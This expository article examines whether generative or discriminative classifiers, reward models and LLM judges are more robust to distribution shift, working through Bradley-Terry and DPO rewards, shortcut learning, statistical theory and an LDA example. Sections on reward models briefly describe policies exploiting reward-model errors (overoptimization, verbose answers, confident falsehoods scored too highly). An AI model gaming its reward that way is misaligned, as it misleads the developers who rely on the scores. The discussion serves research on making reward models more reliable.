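# Generative and discriminative models as judges and reward models: which are more robust?

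## What do "generative" and "discriminative" mean for a classifier, a judge and a reward model?

A classifier assigns a label to an input, such as "spam" to an email or "toxic" to a comment. Several components used with large language models are classifiers in this broad sense. A safety filter sorts requests into harmful and acceptable. A monitor checks the inputs, outputs or internal activity of an AI system in use and flags what looks harmful. A reward model scores a language model's responses, and developers use the scores to train the model or to pick its best answer out of several. When the scorer is itself a language model that writes out a verdict, people usually call it a judge. Nearly all of these systems learn from examples and later receive inputs unlike those examples. A robust system stays accurate on such inputs.

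In statistics, a discriminative classifier learns to predict the label from the input, while a generative classifier learns what inputs look like under each label and picks the label that best accounts for the input. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) reports that generative classifiers depend less on accidental patterns in their training data, which would be useful in a reward model or a monitor. But people who build reward models use "generative" to mean a language model that gives its verdict as text. Such a model is still discriminative in the statistical sense, so evidence about generative classifiers does not carry over to it.

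### Two ways to classify

Write $x$ for the input and $y$ for the label. A discriminative classifier models $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label given the input, and outputs the most probable label. A generative classifier models the likelihood $p(x \mid y)$, which is the probability of the input given the label, and weights it by the prior $p(y)$, which is how common the label is in general:

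$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \; p(x \mid y)\, p(y)$$

This is Bayes' rule, $p(y \mid x) = p(x \mid y)\,p(y)/p(x)$, without the denominator, which is the same for every label and so doesn't affect which one scores highest. Since "generative" has two meanings, "likelihood-based classifier" is a less ambiguous name for this kind of model.

Suppose that 40% of film reviews are positive, and a classifier has to label the review "not bad". Among positive reviews, "not" is the first word with probability 0.1, and "bad" follows it with probability 0.3, so the likelihood of the review is 0.03. Among negative reviews, "not" comes first with probability 0.2, but "bad" follows it with probability only 0.05, so the likelihood is 0.01. Multiplying each likelihood by its prior gives 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.012 for positive and 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006 for negative. These sum to 0.018, the overall probability of the text, so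 the review is positive with probability 0.012/0.018, or two-thirds. An accurate discriminative classifier would output two-thirds directly, but it would have no estimate of the text's overall probability, which indicates how ordinary or strange the review is.

If both classifiers had the exact probabilities, they would always agree. They disagree because real models estimate those probabilities from limited data, with different training objectives. A discriminative classifier can reach a low training loss by relying on any few words that predict the label. A likelihood-based classifier incurs a loss on every word it predicts badly, including words that have no bearing on the label.

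### Three classifiers from one language model

The same kind of network can be used generatively or discriminatively. *Generative or Discriminative?* (Kasa, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways to build a text classifier, three of which matter here. The natural unit of compute is the forward pass, one run of a text through the network.

In a classifier with a **linear head**, the network turns the text into a vector of numbers, $h$. A small matrix $W$ turns $h$ into one score per label, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training minimizes $-\log p(y \mid x)$. Classifying a text takes one forward pass, however many labels there are.

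**When the label comes last**, the developer appends it to the text as one more token and trains the model to predict every token in the sequence. To classify a new text, the developer feeds it in and compares the probabilities of the possible labels as the next token, which again takes one pass. The training loss is $-\log p(x) - \log p(y \mid x)$, so the model learns to predict the text as well as the label, but the classification depends only on $p(y \mid x)$. Kasa and colleagues reasonably call this "pseudo-generative".

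**The label first.** Language models normally begin a sequence with a fixed start token. Li and colleagues replaced it with a special token for the class, so that the model learns to predict the text that follows a given label:

$$\log p(x \mid y) = \sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i},\, y)$$

To classify a text, one runs the model on it once per label, each time with that label's token in front, and picks the label that gives the whole text the lowest loss. With $C$ labels this takes $C$ passes, so a sorter with fifty topics needs fifty. Kasa and colleagues note that running the passes in parallel reduces the waiting time but not the computation. Both papers compare only the likelihoods and leave out $p(y)$, which is equivalent to assuming that all labels are equally common. For "not bad", that would change the odds from 2:1 to 3:1.

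The position of one token looks like a trivial difference, and in theory it is. Both arrangements factor the same joint probability:

$$\log p(x) + \log p(y \mid x) = \log p(x, y) = \log p(y) + \log p(x \mid y)$$

But a model that reads from left to right cannot use a label it has not reached yet. A label-last model therefore learns to predict text in general, and it learns what separates positive from negative reviews only at the single position where the label stands. In a label-first model the label can improve the prediction of every word. (For networks that read in both directions, as Kasa and colleagues note, the placement has no theoretical effect.)

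### Reward models and the Bradley-Terry loss

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. The training data usually consist of pairs: a prompt, a response that a person chose, and a response that the person rejected. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training with such data, describes the standard recipe. One takes a language model, puts a linear head on its internal state at the last token, and reads off a single number $r$. To connect these numbers to the human choices, the recipe borrows the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It sets the probability that response $a$ beats response $b$ to

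$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r_a}}{e^{r_a} + e^{r_b}} = \sigma(r_a - r_b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

and the Bradley-Terry loss for one pair is $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$. If the chosen response scores 2 and the rejected one 1, the model gives the human choice a probability of 0.73 and incurs a loss of 0.31. With the scores swapped, the probability drops to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. Only the difference matters, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing.

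A model of this design is a scalar reward model, and it is discriminative in every sense of the word. Its loss depends on which response was preferred, not on how probable either response is as text.

### The generative judge

A generative judge has no separate head. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, show the model a problem and a proposed solution, append the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and take the probability of the token "Yes" as the score:

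$$r(x, y) = p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, \text{question})$$

Here $y$ is the solution, as is customary in work on language models, and the label is Yes or No. Other judges compare two responses and answer "A" or "B". One can also prompt an off-the-shelf model to act as the judge, without further training. Papers often call this LLM-as-a-judge.

Many judges write out their reasoning before the verdict. This takes more compute, because the model generates the reasoning token by token. A single chain of reasoning can also go wrong, so Zhang and colleagues sample 32 chains per solution and average the probabilities of "Yes".

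With or without reasoning, the judge models $p(\text{verdict} \mid \text{input})$. It generates the verdict but never estimates how probable the response would be if it were good or bad. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) likewise describes the version without reasoning as "using the LLM as a classifier".

A judge that compares two responses can be trained with the same form of loss as a scalar reward model. Suppose the judge must answer A or B, and let $Z_A$ and $Z_B$ be the raw scores that the network gives those tokens. If A is the right answer, the ordinary next-token loss is $-\log \sigma(Z_A - Z_B)$, which is the Bradley-Terry loss with token scores in place of rewards. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) derives this loss for training with label smoothing, which shifts a small share $\epsilon$ of the target probability onto the wrong answer. Smoothing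 adds a term $\epsilon\,(Z_A - Z_B)$, which discourages extreme confidence. The two designs still differ in how they produce scores, because a pairwise judge processes both responses together, whereas a scalar reward model scores each one alone. A judge also keeps the language model's ability to write, so it can reason before answering.

### The implicit reward model

The implicit reward model comes from a method for training language models on preferences without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, usually shortened to DPO, start from the usual goal of such training: find a model $\pi$ that earns high reward while staying close to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, with a constant $\beta$ setting how close. That problem has a known solution, in which the best model reweights the reference model by the reward:

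$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta} \cdot \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to": to make the probabilities of all responses add up to one, the right-hand side still has to be divided by a normalizing term, $Z(x)$. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

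The normalizing term $Z(x)$ would take a great deal of compute to calculate, but it cancels because it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The remaining reward is how much more probable the response is under a language model than under the reference, which one can compute for any language model.

DPO trains this score discriminatively, although the score is a ratio of likelihoods of the text, as in a likelihood-based classifier. It puts the ratio into the Bradley-Terry loss, which falls whenever the reward gap between the chosen and the rejected response grows. Suppose the log-probability of the chosen response drops by 5 during training and that of the rejected response by 15. With $\beta = 0.1$, the difference in reward goes from 0 to 1 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.31, although both responses have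 become less probable. The same change would increase the loss of a model trained to make good responses likely.

### Where the score comes from, and what training rewards

Surveys classify these systems along a single dimension, but they disagree about where the implicit reward belongs. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses "discriminative" for models with a linear head and "generative" for models that produce critiques or token probabilities. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) treats the implicit reward as a third type, while *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) classifies it as discriminative. The surveys disagree because the labels combine two design choices, which are where the score comes from (a head, a verdict token, or the likelihood of the text) and whether the training objective rewards correct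 labels or probable text.

| System | Source of the score | What training rewards | What it models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with a linear head | Head | Correct labels | $p(\text{label} \mid \text{text})$ |
| Label-last model | Label token | Probable text and correct labels | $p(\text{text})$ and $p(\text{label} \mid \text{text})$; only the latter decides |
| Likelihood-based classifier (label first) | Likelihood of the whole text under each label | Probable text, given the label | $p(\text{text} \mid \text{label})$ |
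| Scalar reward model | Head | Correct preferences | $p(\text{preference} \mid \text{prompt, responses})$ |
| Generative judge, verdict only | Verdict token | Correct verdicts | $p(\text{verdict} \mid \text{input})$ |
| Generative judge with reasoning | Verdict token after the reasoning | Correct verdicts, often also probable reasoning | $p(\text{reasoning, verdict} \mid \text{input})$ |
| Implicit reward model | Likelihood of the response, relative to a reference model | Correct preferences | $p(\text{preference} \mid \text{prompt, responses})$ |

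Only the label-first row is generative in the statistical sense. The implicit reward model gets its score from the same source as the label-first row, while the scalar reward model has nothing in common with that row. But the implicit and scalar reward models have the same training objective, and Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) use this in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* to isolate the effect of where the score comes from.

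In *Discriminative models, not discriminative training*, Minka (2005) gives a reason to consider the training objective when deciding what to call a model. Suppose someone writes down a generative formula, $p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$, but adjusts its parameters only to get $p(y \mid x)$ right. This was commonly called "a generative model with discriminative training", but Minka argues that it is a different model, with one set of parameters that predicts the label, a separate set that would describe the inputs, and no constraint linking the two. The extra freedom can improve the fit to the labels, but it also removes the requirement to account for the input, and any added robustness of a likelihood-based classifier would have to come from that requirement. By the same reasoning, an implicit reward model is a discriminative model written in the notation of likelihoods.

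Some judges don't fit neatly into the table. Zhang and colleagues also train their judge to write correct solutions, and Wang and colleagues train theirs to produce pairs of responses before training it on preference labels. Both groups take the score from the verdict token. Among the classifiers, these judges are most similar to the label-last model, which also learns to produce text but doesn't use the probability of that text to decide.

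### Shortcuts and how to measure them

A core feature is what the label describes, while a spurious feature is only correlated with the label in the training data. A standard test case is CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities. The task is to tell whether a person's hair is blond, and the data contain very few blond men. Hair colour is the core feature and gender is the spurious one. A classifier that treats "man" as evidence for "not blond" will be right most of the time on photographs like these. A rule like this, which works on the training distribution but fails outside it, is called a shortcut.

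Reward models learn shortcuts too. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Polite, careful answers often include an apology, so the pattern may well have been useful on the training pairs, but an apology does not make an answer good.

Average accuracy can be high even when a classifier relies on a shortcut, because the examples on which the shortcut fails are rare. Researchers therefore group the data by both label and spurious feature, which for CelebA gives blond women, blond men, non-blond women and non-blond men. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) uses such groups in CelebA and two other datasets. Li and colleagues found that an ordinary discriminative classifier reached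 92.4% on CelebA test images that resembled the training data but 50.5% on the worst group, about the same as random guessing between two labels.

A different measure deals with the fact that better models tend to do better everywhere. If a new classifier beats an old one on shifted data, it may simply be a better classifier. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) corrects for this by plotting the accuracy of many standard models on ordinary test data against their accuracy on shifted data. The resulting trend $\beta$ predicts the shifted accuracy of a model from its ordinary accuracy, and effective robustness is the amount by which a model exceeds the prediction:

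$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\big)$$

If standard models with 90% ordinary accuracy score 70% under some shift, a model that scores 90% ordinarily and 76% under the shift has an effective robustness of six percentage points.

Effective robustness can mislead on its own. Suppose standard models with 70% ordinary accuracy score 50% under the shift, and a new method lowers a model's ordinary accuracy from 90% to 70% and its shifted accuracy from 70% to 60%. The model now has an effective robustness of ten points, although it does worse on both tests than before. The same paper therefore also reports relative robustness, which is the change in shifted accuracy that a method causes, and says a useful method should be positive on both measures. This check matters for any classifier that gives up ordinary accuracy to be more stable under shift.

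### Four kinds of shift

Distribution shift is any difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on. Four kinds come up often in research on classifiers and reward models, and a model that is robust to one can fail under another.

**Group proportions** can change while the groups stay the same, as when a hair-colour classifier trained on few blond men is tested on many. Worst-group accuracy is the natural measure here because it does not depend on the size of each group.

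In a **domain shift**, the inputs come from a new source. Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images, has training images from three hospitals and test images from a fourth, so quirks of slide staining that correlated with the label in the training hospitals may not do so in the fourth. A judge trained on preferences about casual chat and then used to judge mathematics faces the same kind of change.

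A change in **wording** alters the surface of a text but not its content. *reWordBench* (2025), a benchmark from Meta, rewrites the inputs of reward models in ways that should not change the ranking of the responses. The usual measure is ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the better response gets the higher score, and guessing yields 50%. Strong reward models lost considerable accuracy even under small rewrites. Some fell significantly below 50%, which means the rewrites led them to prefer the worse response more often than the better one.

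Training a language model (the "policy") against a reward model causes a distribution shift. The reward model learns from responses that some earlier model wrote, but the policy moves towards whatever scores well and soon writes responses unlike any in the preference data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the reward-model generalization gap as the difference between how well the reward model predicts preferences on its training distribution and how well it predicts them on the optimized policy's outputs. Typical results of this gap are verbose answers and confident falsehoods that the reward model scores too highly.

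When the gap grows large enough, the result is overoptimization. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the usual pattern, in which the learned reward keeps rising while quality as people would judge it improves for a time and then often declines. Measuring this with human raters throughout training would be slow and expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses a "gold" reward model in place of the raters. The gold model labels the data for a proxy reward model, the policy trains against the proxy, and the experimenter tracks the gold score.

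A fixed test set can capture changes in group proportions, domain or wording, but not the shift that a policy causes, because the responses that would expose the reward model's errors do not exist until a policy has trained against it. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) therefore, like earlier evaluations, separates a judge's accuracy on a fixed test set from the quality of the policy trained on its verdicts.

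## What does theory predict about robustness under distribution shift?

With unlimited data, and models flexible enough to represent the truth, theory predicts no difference in robustness at all. Both kinds of classifier then arrive at the same $p(y \mid x)$, so they make the same mistakes, under distribution shift as much as anywhere else. (The argument covers only inputs that could have occurred in training. Where an input has zero probability under every label, the data don't determine either classifier's answer.)

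The shared function uses spurious features. Suppose a feature agrees with the label in 90% of the training examples of each class and is independent of the other features given the label. It then multiplies the odds of the label it points to by 0.9/0.1 = 9. Ignoring it would give worse probabilities on the training distribution, so neither training objective rewards doing so. If the feature mostly points to the wrong label in deployment, both classifiers still multiply that label's odds by nine.

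So any difference in robustness between generative and discriminative models must come from too little data, a model that cannot represent the truth, or a training process that favours some solutions over others that fit equally well. Having to account for the whole input is not enough by itself to make a model avoid shortcuts.

### How fast each kind learns

Statisticians have studied the effect of limited data since the 1970s, mostly with two linear classifiers. Logistic regression, which is discriminative, computes a weighted sum of the features, turns it into a probability with the function $\sigma$, and fits the weights to the labels. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) is generative. It fits a Gaussian (a multidimensional bell curve) to the inputs of each class, with a separate mean for each class and a shared covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the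 features vary together. LDA's decision rule is also a weighted sum, so the two methods choose from the same set of rules and differ only in how they pick the weights.

Efron (1975) compared them on data that really do come from two Gaussians with the same covariance. Both methods then approach the lowest possible error, $\text{err}^*$, and what matters is how quickly. Lee and Wang (2012), in *Does Modeling Lead to More Accurate Classification?*, write the relative efficiency of logistic regression as

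$$\lim_{n \to \infty} \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{err}_{\text{LDA}} - \text{err}^*]}{\mathbb{E}[\text{err}_{\text{logistic}} - \text{err}^*]}$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples. Efron found values typically between one half and two thirds. Since the excess error of each method shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, an efficiency of one half means that logistic regression needs twice as many examples to get equally close to the optimum. LDA gains this advantage from the positions of the inputs, which logistic regression takes as given.

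Lee and Wang extended the comparison to methods that never estimate a probability. When the lowest possible error was between 4% and 10%, support vector machines, which look for the boundary with the widest margin, were two fifths to two thirds as efficient as LDA, and boosting was one fifth to one half as efficient. However, one smoothed variant of the support vector machine beat logistic regression.

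Real data are rarely Gaussian, and a generative model with wrong assumptions may never reach the lowest possible error. Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, studied this case with naive Bayes, a generative classifier that treats the features as independent of each other within each class. They proved that with unlimited data, logistic regression does at least as well as naive Bayes, because it converges to the best linear rule and naive Bayes converges to some linear rule. They also proved that with $d$ features, naive Bayes may need only on the order of $\log d$ examples to get close to its own final error, compared with on the order of $d$ for logistic regression. Going from a thousand features to a million doubles $\log d$ but multiplies $d$ by a thousand.

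The logarithm arises because naive Bayes estimates each parameter separately, by counting how often a feature occurs in a class. The chance that any one estimate is badly off falls exponentially with the number of examples. There are about $2d$ estimates, so the chance that at least one is badly off is at most $2d$ times as large, and a number of examples proportional to $\log d$ is enough to keep it small. Accurate parameters guarantee accurate decisions only if few inputs lie close to the decision boundary. Ng and Jordan show that few do when a fixed fraction of the features carries information about the label and the features don't depend on each other too strongly.

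Together, the two results predict a crossover, with naive Bayes more accurate on small training sets and logistic regression more accurate on large ones. Ng and Jordan tested this prediction on 15 standard datasets, and it held up well. In a few cases logistic regression never caught up, mostly on datasets too small to show whether it would with more data.

Xue and Titterington (2008), in *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"*, repeated the experiments and were less convinced. They saw the crossover on all eight datasets with continuous features but on only three of the seven with discrete features. For the continuous datasets, the generative method was LDA without correlations between features. Xue and Titterington also objected to comparing naive Bayes with logistic regression, because only naive Bayes assumes independent features, so the comparison mixes the effects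 of generative training and a strong extra assumption. When they compared logistic regression with LDA using a full covariance matrix, which drops that assumption, the crossover appeared on six of the eight continuous datasets, and the two methods performed about equally with larger training sets.

I think their simulations are more informative, because the true distribution is known. On data that satisfied LDA's assumptions, LDA was best at every training size, with no crossover. On data that badly violated them, logistic regression generally did better, particularly with many examples. Xue and Titterington conclude that the choice depends on whether one is more confident in the model of $p(y \mid x)$ or of $p(x, y)$.

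These results also apply in part to deep networks. In *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) extended the $\log d$ versus $d$ result to more than two classes and to the loss used in practice for logistic regression. The 2001 proof had assumed that training directly minimizes the number of training errors, which is impractical. They then trained both classifiers on features from seven frozen vision networks, using two image datasets. Naive Bayes approached its final error faster in every case, but this helps little when the final error is high, and the crossover appeared in only about half of the cases, mainly with networks that had learned from labelled images or from captions.

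Kasa and colleagues trained transformers from scratch and found that the crossover depends on model size. With one layer, every method was close to random guessing on small training sets, and only the discriminative classifier kept improving as data increased. With twelve layers, the generative models performed better when data were scarce.

These results concern test data from the training distribution. They describe how much data a classifier needs before it stops fitting accidents of a small sample, and needing less may help with patterns that exist only in that sample. It doesn't help with a spurious correlation that holds across the whole training population, because more data from that population will show the same correlation. Wrong assumptions can even make a generative classifier worse here. Suppose ten features are exact copies of the spurious feature described above, as neighbouring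 patches of an image background nearly are. Together they should still multiply the odds by nine, but naive Bayes treats them as ten independent pieces of evidence and multiplies the odds by $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion. Logistic regression can divide one feature's weight among the ten copies, which keeps the total factor at nine.

### The direction of causation

Another argument concerns which part of the data distribution is likely to stay the same after a shift. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) assumes that the mechanism by which a cause produces its effect is independent of how common each cause is. A change in the distribution of causes then gives no reason to expect the mechanism to change.

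Sometimes the label causes the input. A person who intends to write a 7 produces an image of a 7, and a film reviewer's opinion produces the text of the review. Schölkopf and colleagues call predicting the label from the input in such cases anticausal, because it runs from effect to cause. The mechanism is $p(x \mid y)$, so it stays stable, while $p(y \mid x)$ changes whenever the labels become more or less common. They therefore recommend modelling $p(x \mid y)$ first and then applying Bayes' rule, as a likelihood-based classifier does. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), looking back on the argument, notes that machine learning classifiers more often seemed to predict causes from effects than the reverse.

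If only the label frequencies change, from $p(y)$ to $p'(y)$, one can correct the classifier without retraining it:

$$p'(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\, p'(y)}{\sum_{k} p(x \mid k)\, p'(k)}$$

This looks like an advantage for likelihood-based classifiers, which have $p(x \mid y)$ at hand. But Bayes' rule also says that $p(x \mid y)$ is proportional to $p(y \mid x)/p(y)$ for a given input, and substituting this gives a correction for a discriminative classifier:

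$$p'(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p(y \mid x)\, \frac{p'(y)}{p(y)}$$

If a diagnostic classifier trained on equal numbers of sick and healthy people gives a patient a 90% chance of being sick, the odds are 9 to 1. In a clinic where only 5% of patients are sick, the correction multiplies those odds by (0.05/0.5)/(0.95/0.5), or about 0.053, which lowers the probability to 32%. The calculation is the same for generative and discriminative classifiers, as long as the discriminative one outputs accurate probabilities and not just correct labels. It also requires the new label frequencies. Schölkopf and colleagues point out that one can infer these from unlabelled inputs, provided different label frequencies always produce different input distributions.

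Adjusting $p(y)$ does not correct for shortcuts. When the share of men among blond people changes, $p(x \mid y)$ changes too, because gender is part of what the photograph shows. The conditional distribution that a likelihood-based classifier learned then no longer holds. The causal argument for modelling $p(x \mid y)$ covers changes in how common each label is, so it gives no reason to expect better worst-group accuracy.

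In other problems the input causes the label, as when a person reads a comment and rates it as toxic. The stable part is then $p(y \mid x)$, which is what a discriminative classifier estimates. Under the same independence assumption, the distribution of inputs contains no information about $p(y \mid x)$. Schölkopf and colleagues conclude that extra unlabelled inputs cannot help in these problems, although they can when the label is the cause.

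Preference labels seem to belong here. In the causal diagram in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025), the prompt and the two responses determine the rewards that a person privately assigns to the responses, and these rewards determine which response the person marks as better. Combining this diagram with the 2012 argument suggests that a reward model should predict the label from the text, and that modelling how good and bad responses are distributed has no causal justification. This inference depends on who does the rating. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask more specialized questions than other users and prefer more technical answers. If people rate answers to their own prompts, expertise affects both the text and the label, and the relation between them may change when the mix of users does.

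A learned approximation to $p(y \mid x)$ may become inaccurate when the inputs shift, even if the true $p(y \mid x)$ is stable. Schölkopf and colleagues warn that a method trained on finite data may prefer a simple function that fits well where training inputs were common and badly where they were rare. For a reward model, the rare inputs include responses that a policy drifts towards during its training. The causal argument identifies the right quantity to estimate for those responses, but there is still little data to estimate it from.

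### What LDA does with a shortcut

Li and colleagues analyse shortcuts in a setting simple enough to work through by hand. The label $y$ is $-1$ or $+1$ equally often. A core feature follows a Gaussian with mean $y$ and standard deviation $s$. A spurious feature equals $yB$ with probability 0.9 and $-yB$ otherwise, where the constant $B$ sets its size. The minority group consists of the examples where the spurious feature has the wrong sign. Their experiments add many noise features unrelated to the label, but it is simpler to leave these out at first and assume unlimited data.

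LDA gives each feature a weight equal to the difference between its two class means, divided by its variance within a class. (In general one multiplies by the inverse of the covariance matrix. Here the two features are independent within each class, so the matrix is diagonal.) The core feature has means $-1$ and $+1$ and variance $s^2$, so its weight is $2/s^2$. The spurious feature has means $-0.8B$ and $+0.8B$, and its variance is $B^2 - (0.8B)^2 = 0.36B^2$:

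$$w_{\text{core}} = \frac{2}{s^2}, \qquad w_{\text{spu}} = \frac{1.6B}{0.36B^2} = \frac{4.44}{B}$$

Multiplying the second weight by a feature value of $\pm B$ gives a contribution of $\pm 4.44$ for any $B$, so making the shortcut larger has no effect on LDA in the limit.

LDA classifies a minority example with $y = +1$ correctly if $(2/s^2)\,x_{\text{core}} > 4.44$. With $s = 0.15$, the value Li and colleagues mainly use, the core weight $2/s^2$ is 88.9 and the condition is $x_{\text{core}} > 0.05$. The core feature has mean 1, more than six standard deviations above that threshold, so LDA makes almost no errors. With $s = 0.6$, the core weight falls to 5.56 and the threshold rises to 0.8. The threshold is then only a third of a standard deviation below the mean, so LDA gets about 37% of the minority wrong.

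The exact posterior does much better than LDA. The spurious feature should contribute $\log 9 = 2.20$ to the log-odds, about half of what it contributes under LDA. LDA overestimates the contribution because it models a two-valued feature as Gaussian. With the correct contribution, the threshold at $s = 0.6$ falls to 0.40 and the minority error falls to 16%. A rule that uses only the core feature is wrong 5% of the time in both groups.

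| Rule, at $s = 0.6$ with unlimited data | Majority error | Minority error | Average error in training distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature alone | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Exact posterior | 1.0% | 15.7% | 2.5% |
| LDA | 0.1% | 36.9% | 3.8% |

The exact posterior has the lowest average error, but its minority error is three times that of the core-only rule, which illustrates the limit argument from the start of the section. Logistic regression would also reach the exact posterior here, because the true log-odds are a weighted sum of the two features. So with unlimited data and a noisy core feature, the discriminative classifier is more robust, and the generative classifier fails because its model is wrong. A likelihood-based classifier that represented the spurious feature as two-valued would match logistic regression.

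Li and colleagues found the same reversal in their experiments with noise features. When they raised $s$ from 0.15 to 0.6, LDA went from clearly better than logistic regression on the minority to consistently worse, both on ordinary test data and under shift. They say LDA favours consistently predictive features, which fits the division by variance. Robustness then requires the core feature to be very consistent, and being the better of the two features isn't enough. At $s = 0.6$ it is still the better one, with an error of 5% on its own against 10% for the spurious feature.

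### Why logistic regression relies on the shortcut when data are scarce

With unlimited data and $s = 0.15$, both LDA and logistic regression would classify almost perfectly. Li and colleagues report an advantage for LDA when data is limited and there are 1,024 noise features, each with a variance of 0.36. Logistic regression kept substantial weight on the spurious feature until it had thousands of training examples, while LDA put almost none on it with as few as 16 examples. Their accuracy on ordinary test data was about the same, so a developer who measured only that would have had no reason to prefer either.

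When there are fewer examples than features, many different weighted sums classify the whole training set correctly. Gradient descent on the logistic loss tends towards one of them, the max-margin solution, which has the smallest sum of squared weights that keeps every training example at least a fixed distance on the correct side of the boundary.

A preference for small weights favours memorization. To give every example a margin of 1 from the core feature alone, the rule needs a core weight of about 1, and so a squared norm of about 1. But each example also has its own random pattern across the noise features, with a squared length of about 1,024 × 0.36 = 369. Weights aligned with that pattern can give that one example a margin of 1 with a squared norm of only 1/369. Patterns of different examples hardly overlap, so memorizing 32 examples this way takes a squared norm of about 32/369, or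 0.09, far less than learning the core feature takes.

The max-margin rule therefore consists largely of memorized noise, plus smaller weights on the two informative features. These smaller weights are roughly proportional to how strongly each feature goes with the label on average, which is 1 for the core feature and $0.8B$ for the spurious one. The weights aren't divided by the variance, so the core feature gets no extra weight for being almost perfectly reliable. Unlike in LDA, the size of the spurious feature also matters, because its contribution is proportional to $0.8B \times B$, which grows with the square of $B$.

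With $B = 1$ and 32 examples, the two features together contribute 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 to the correct answer in the majority group and 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 in the minority group. On a new example, the memorized noise weights add a random amount with a standard deviation of about 2 in the same units. The resulting error is roughly 19% for the majority and 46%, close to guessing, for the minority. The spurious feature partly compensates for the memorized noise only in the majority group, where it favors the correct answer. Li and colleagues observe the same thing in the fitted weights. Logistic regression puts more weight on noise than LDA does, and reaches good accuracy on ordinary test data only by also using the spurious feature.

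Some of LDA's advantage with 16 examples could come from a workaround in its implementation rather than from modelling the inputs. LDA's formula requires the inverse of the covariance matrix, but as Ng and Jordan note, a full covariance matrix estimated from fewer examples than features has no inverse. Any implementation then needs a workaround, such as the small constant that Ng and Jordan added to the diagonal in their experiments.

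For deep networks, Li and colleagues offer a related explanation based on the training signal. The gradient of the logistic loss with respect to the score equals in magnitude the error in the predicted probability. An example that the network gets right with probability 0.99 therefore contributes a gradient of 0.01, compared with 0.5 at the start of training. Once the network uses a shortcut to classify most examples confidently, those examples contribute little gradient for learning the core feature, and the network can memorize the few that remain. A likelihood-based model still has to predict the rest of the input, so its gradient doesn't shrink in this way. This argument concerns training dynamics and doesn't depend on Gaussian data, but it doesn't guarantee that what the model additionally learns is relevant to the label.

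### When each kind should win

Li and colleagues tested how far the advantage extends by varying the size of the shortcut and the variance of the noise features, with 32 training examples and 1,024 features. They mapped which classifier did better for each combination and called the maps generalization phase diagrams, after the charts that show whether a substance is solid, liquid or gas at a given pressure and temperature.

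Where the noise features are small, logistic regression is better both on ordinary test data and under shift. This agrees with the cost calculation above. If the noise variance were 0.001, memorizing a single example would have a cost of about 1, the same as learning the core feature for all of them. Where the noise is large, LDA is better on both. In a region between these, logistic regression is better on ordinary data and LDA is better under shift, because there is enough noise to encourage some memorization, but the shortcut is strong enough to keep logistic regression performing well on ordinary test data. LDA is almost never better on ordinary data but worse under shift.

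In separate maps for larger values of $s$, LDA relies more on the spurious and noise features as the core feature becomes less reliable. The authors conclude that there is "no free lunch", but they expect generative classifiers to do comparatively better as shortcuts or noise get stronger.

The maps are hard to apply in advance because, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, a photograph or a paragraph has no obvious $B$ or noise variance to measure before choosing a classifier. They assign their five real benchmarks to regions of the map based on accuracies they had already observed, so the assignment can't count as a successful prediction.

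## Do likelihood-based classifiers avoid shortcuts in practice?

Likelihood-based classifiers often avoid shortcuts on images, sometimes by a wide margin. The evidence on text conflicts. Two research groups tested label-first language models on the same dataset of online comments and reached opposite conclusions, probably in part because their classifiers differed in how readily they flagged comments as toxic, which is separate from whether they relied on a shortcut.

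### How a diffusion model classifies an image

Nearly all the image evidence comes from diffusion models, the kind of network behind image generators such as Stable Diffusion. During training, the developer adds random noise to an image, and the network learns to predict that noise from the noisy image. Many of these networks also receive a label or caption, such as "dog", which makes the noise easier to predict because it indicates what the original image shows.

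Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, used this to turn a trained diffusion model into a classifier without any further training. To classify an image $x$:

1. Draw a noise level $t$ between 1 and 1,000 and a pattern of random noise $\epsilon$.
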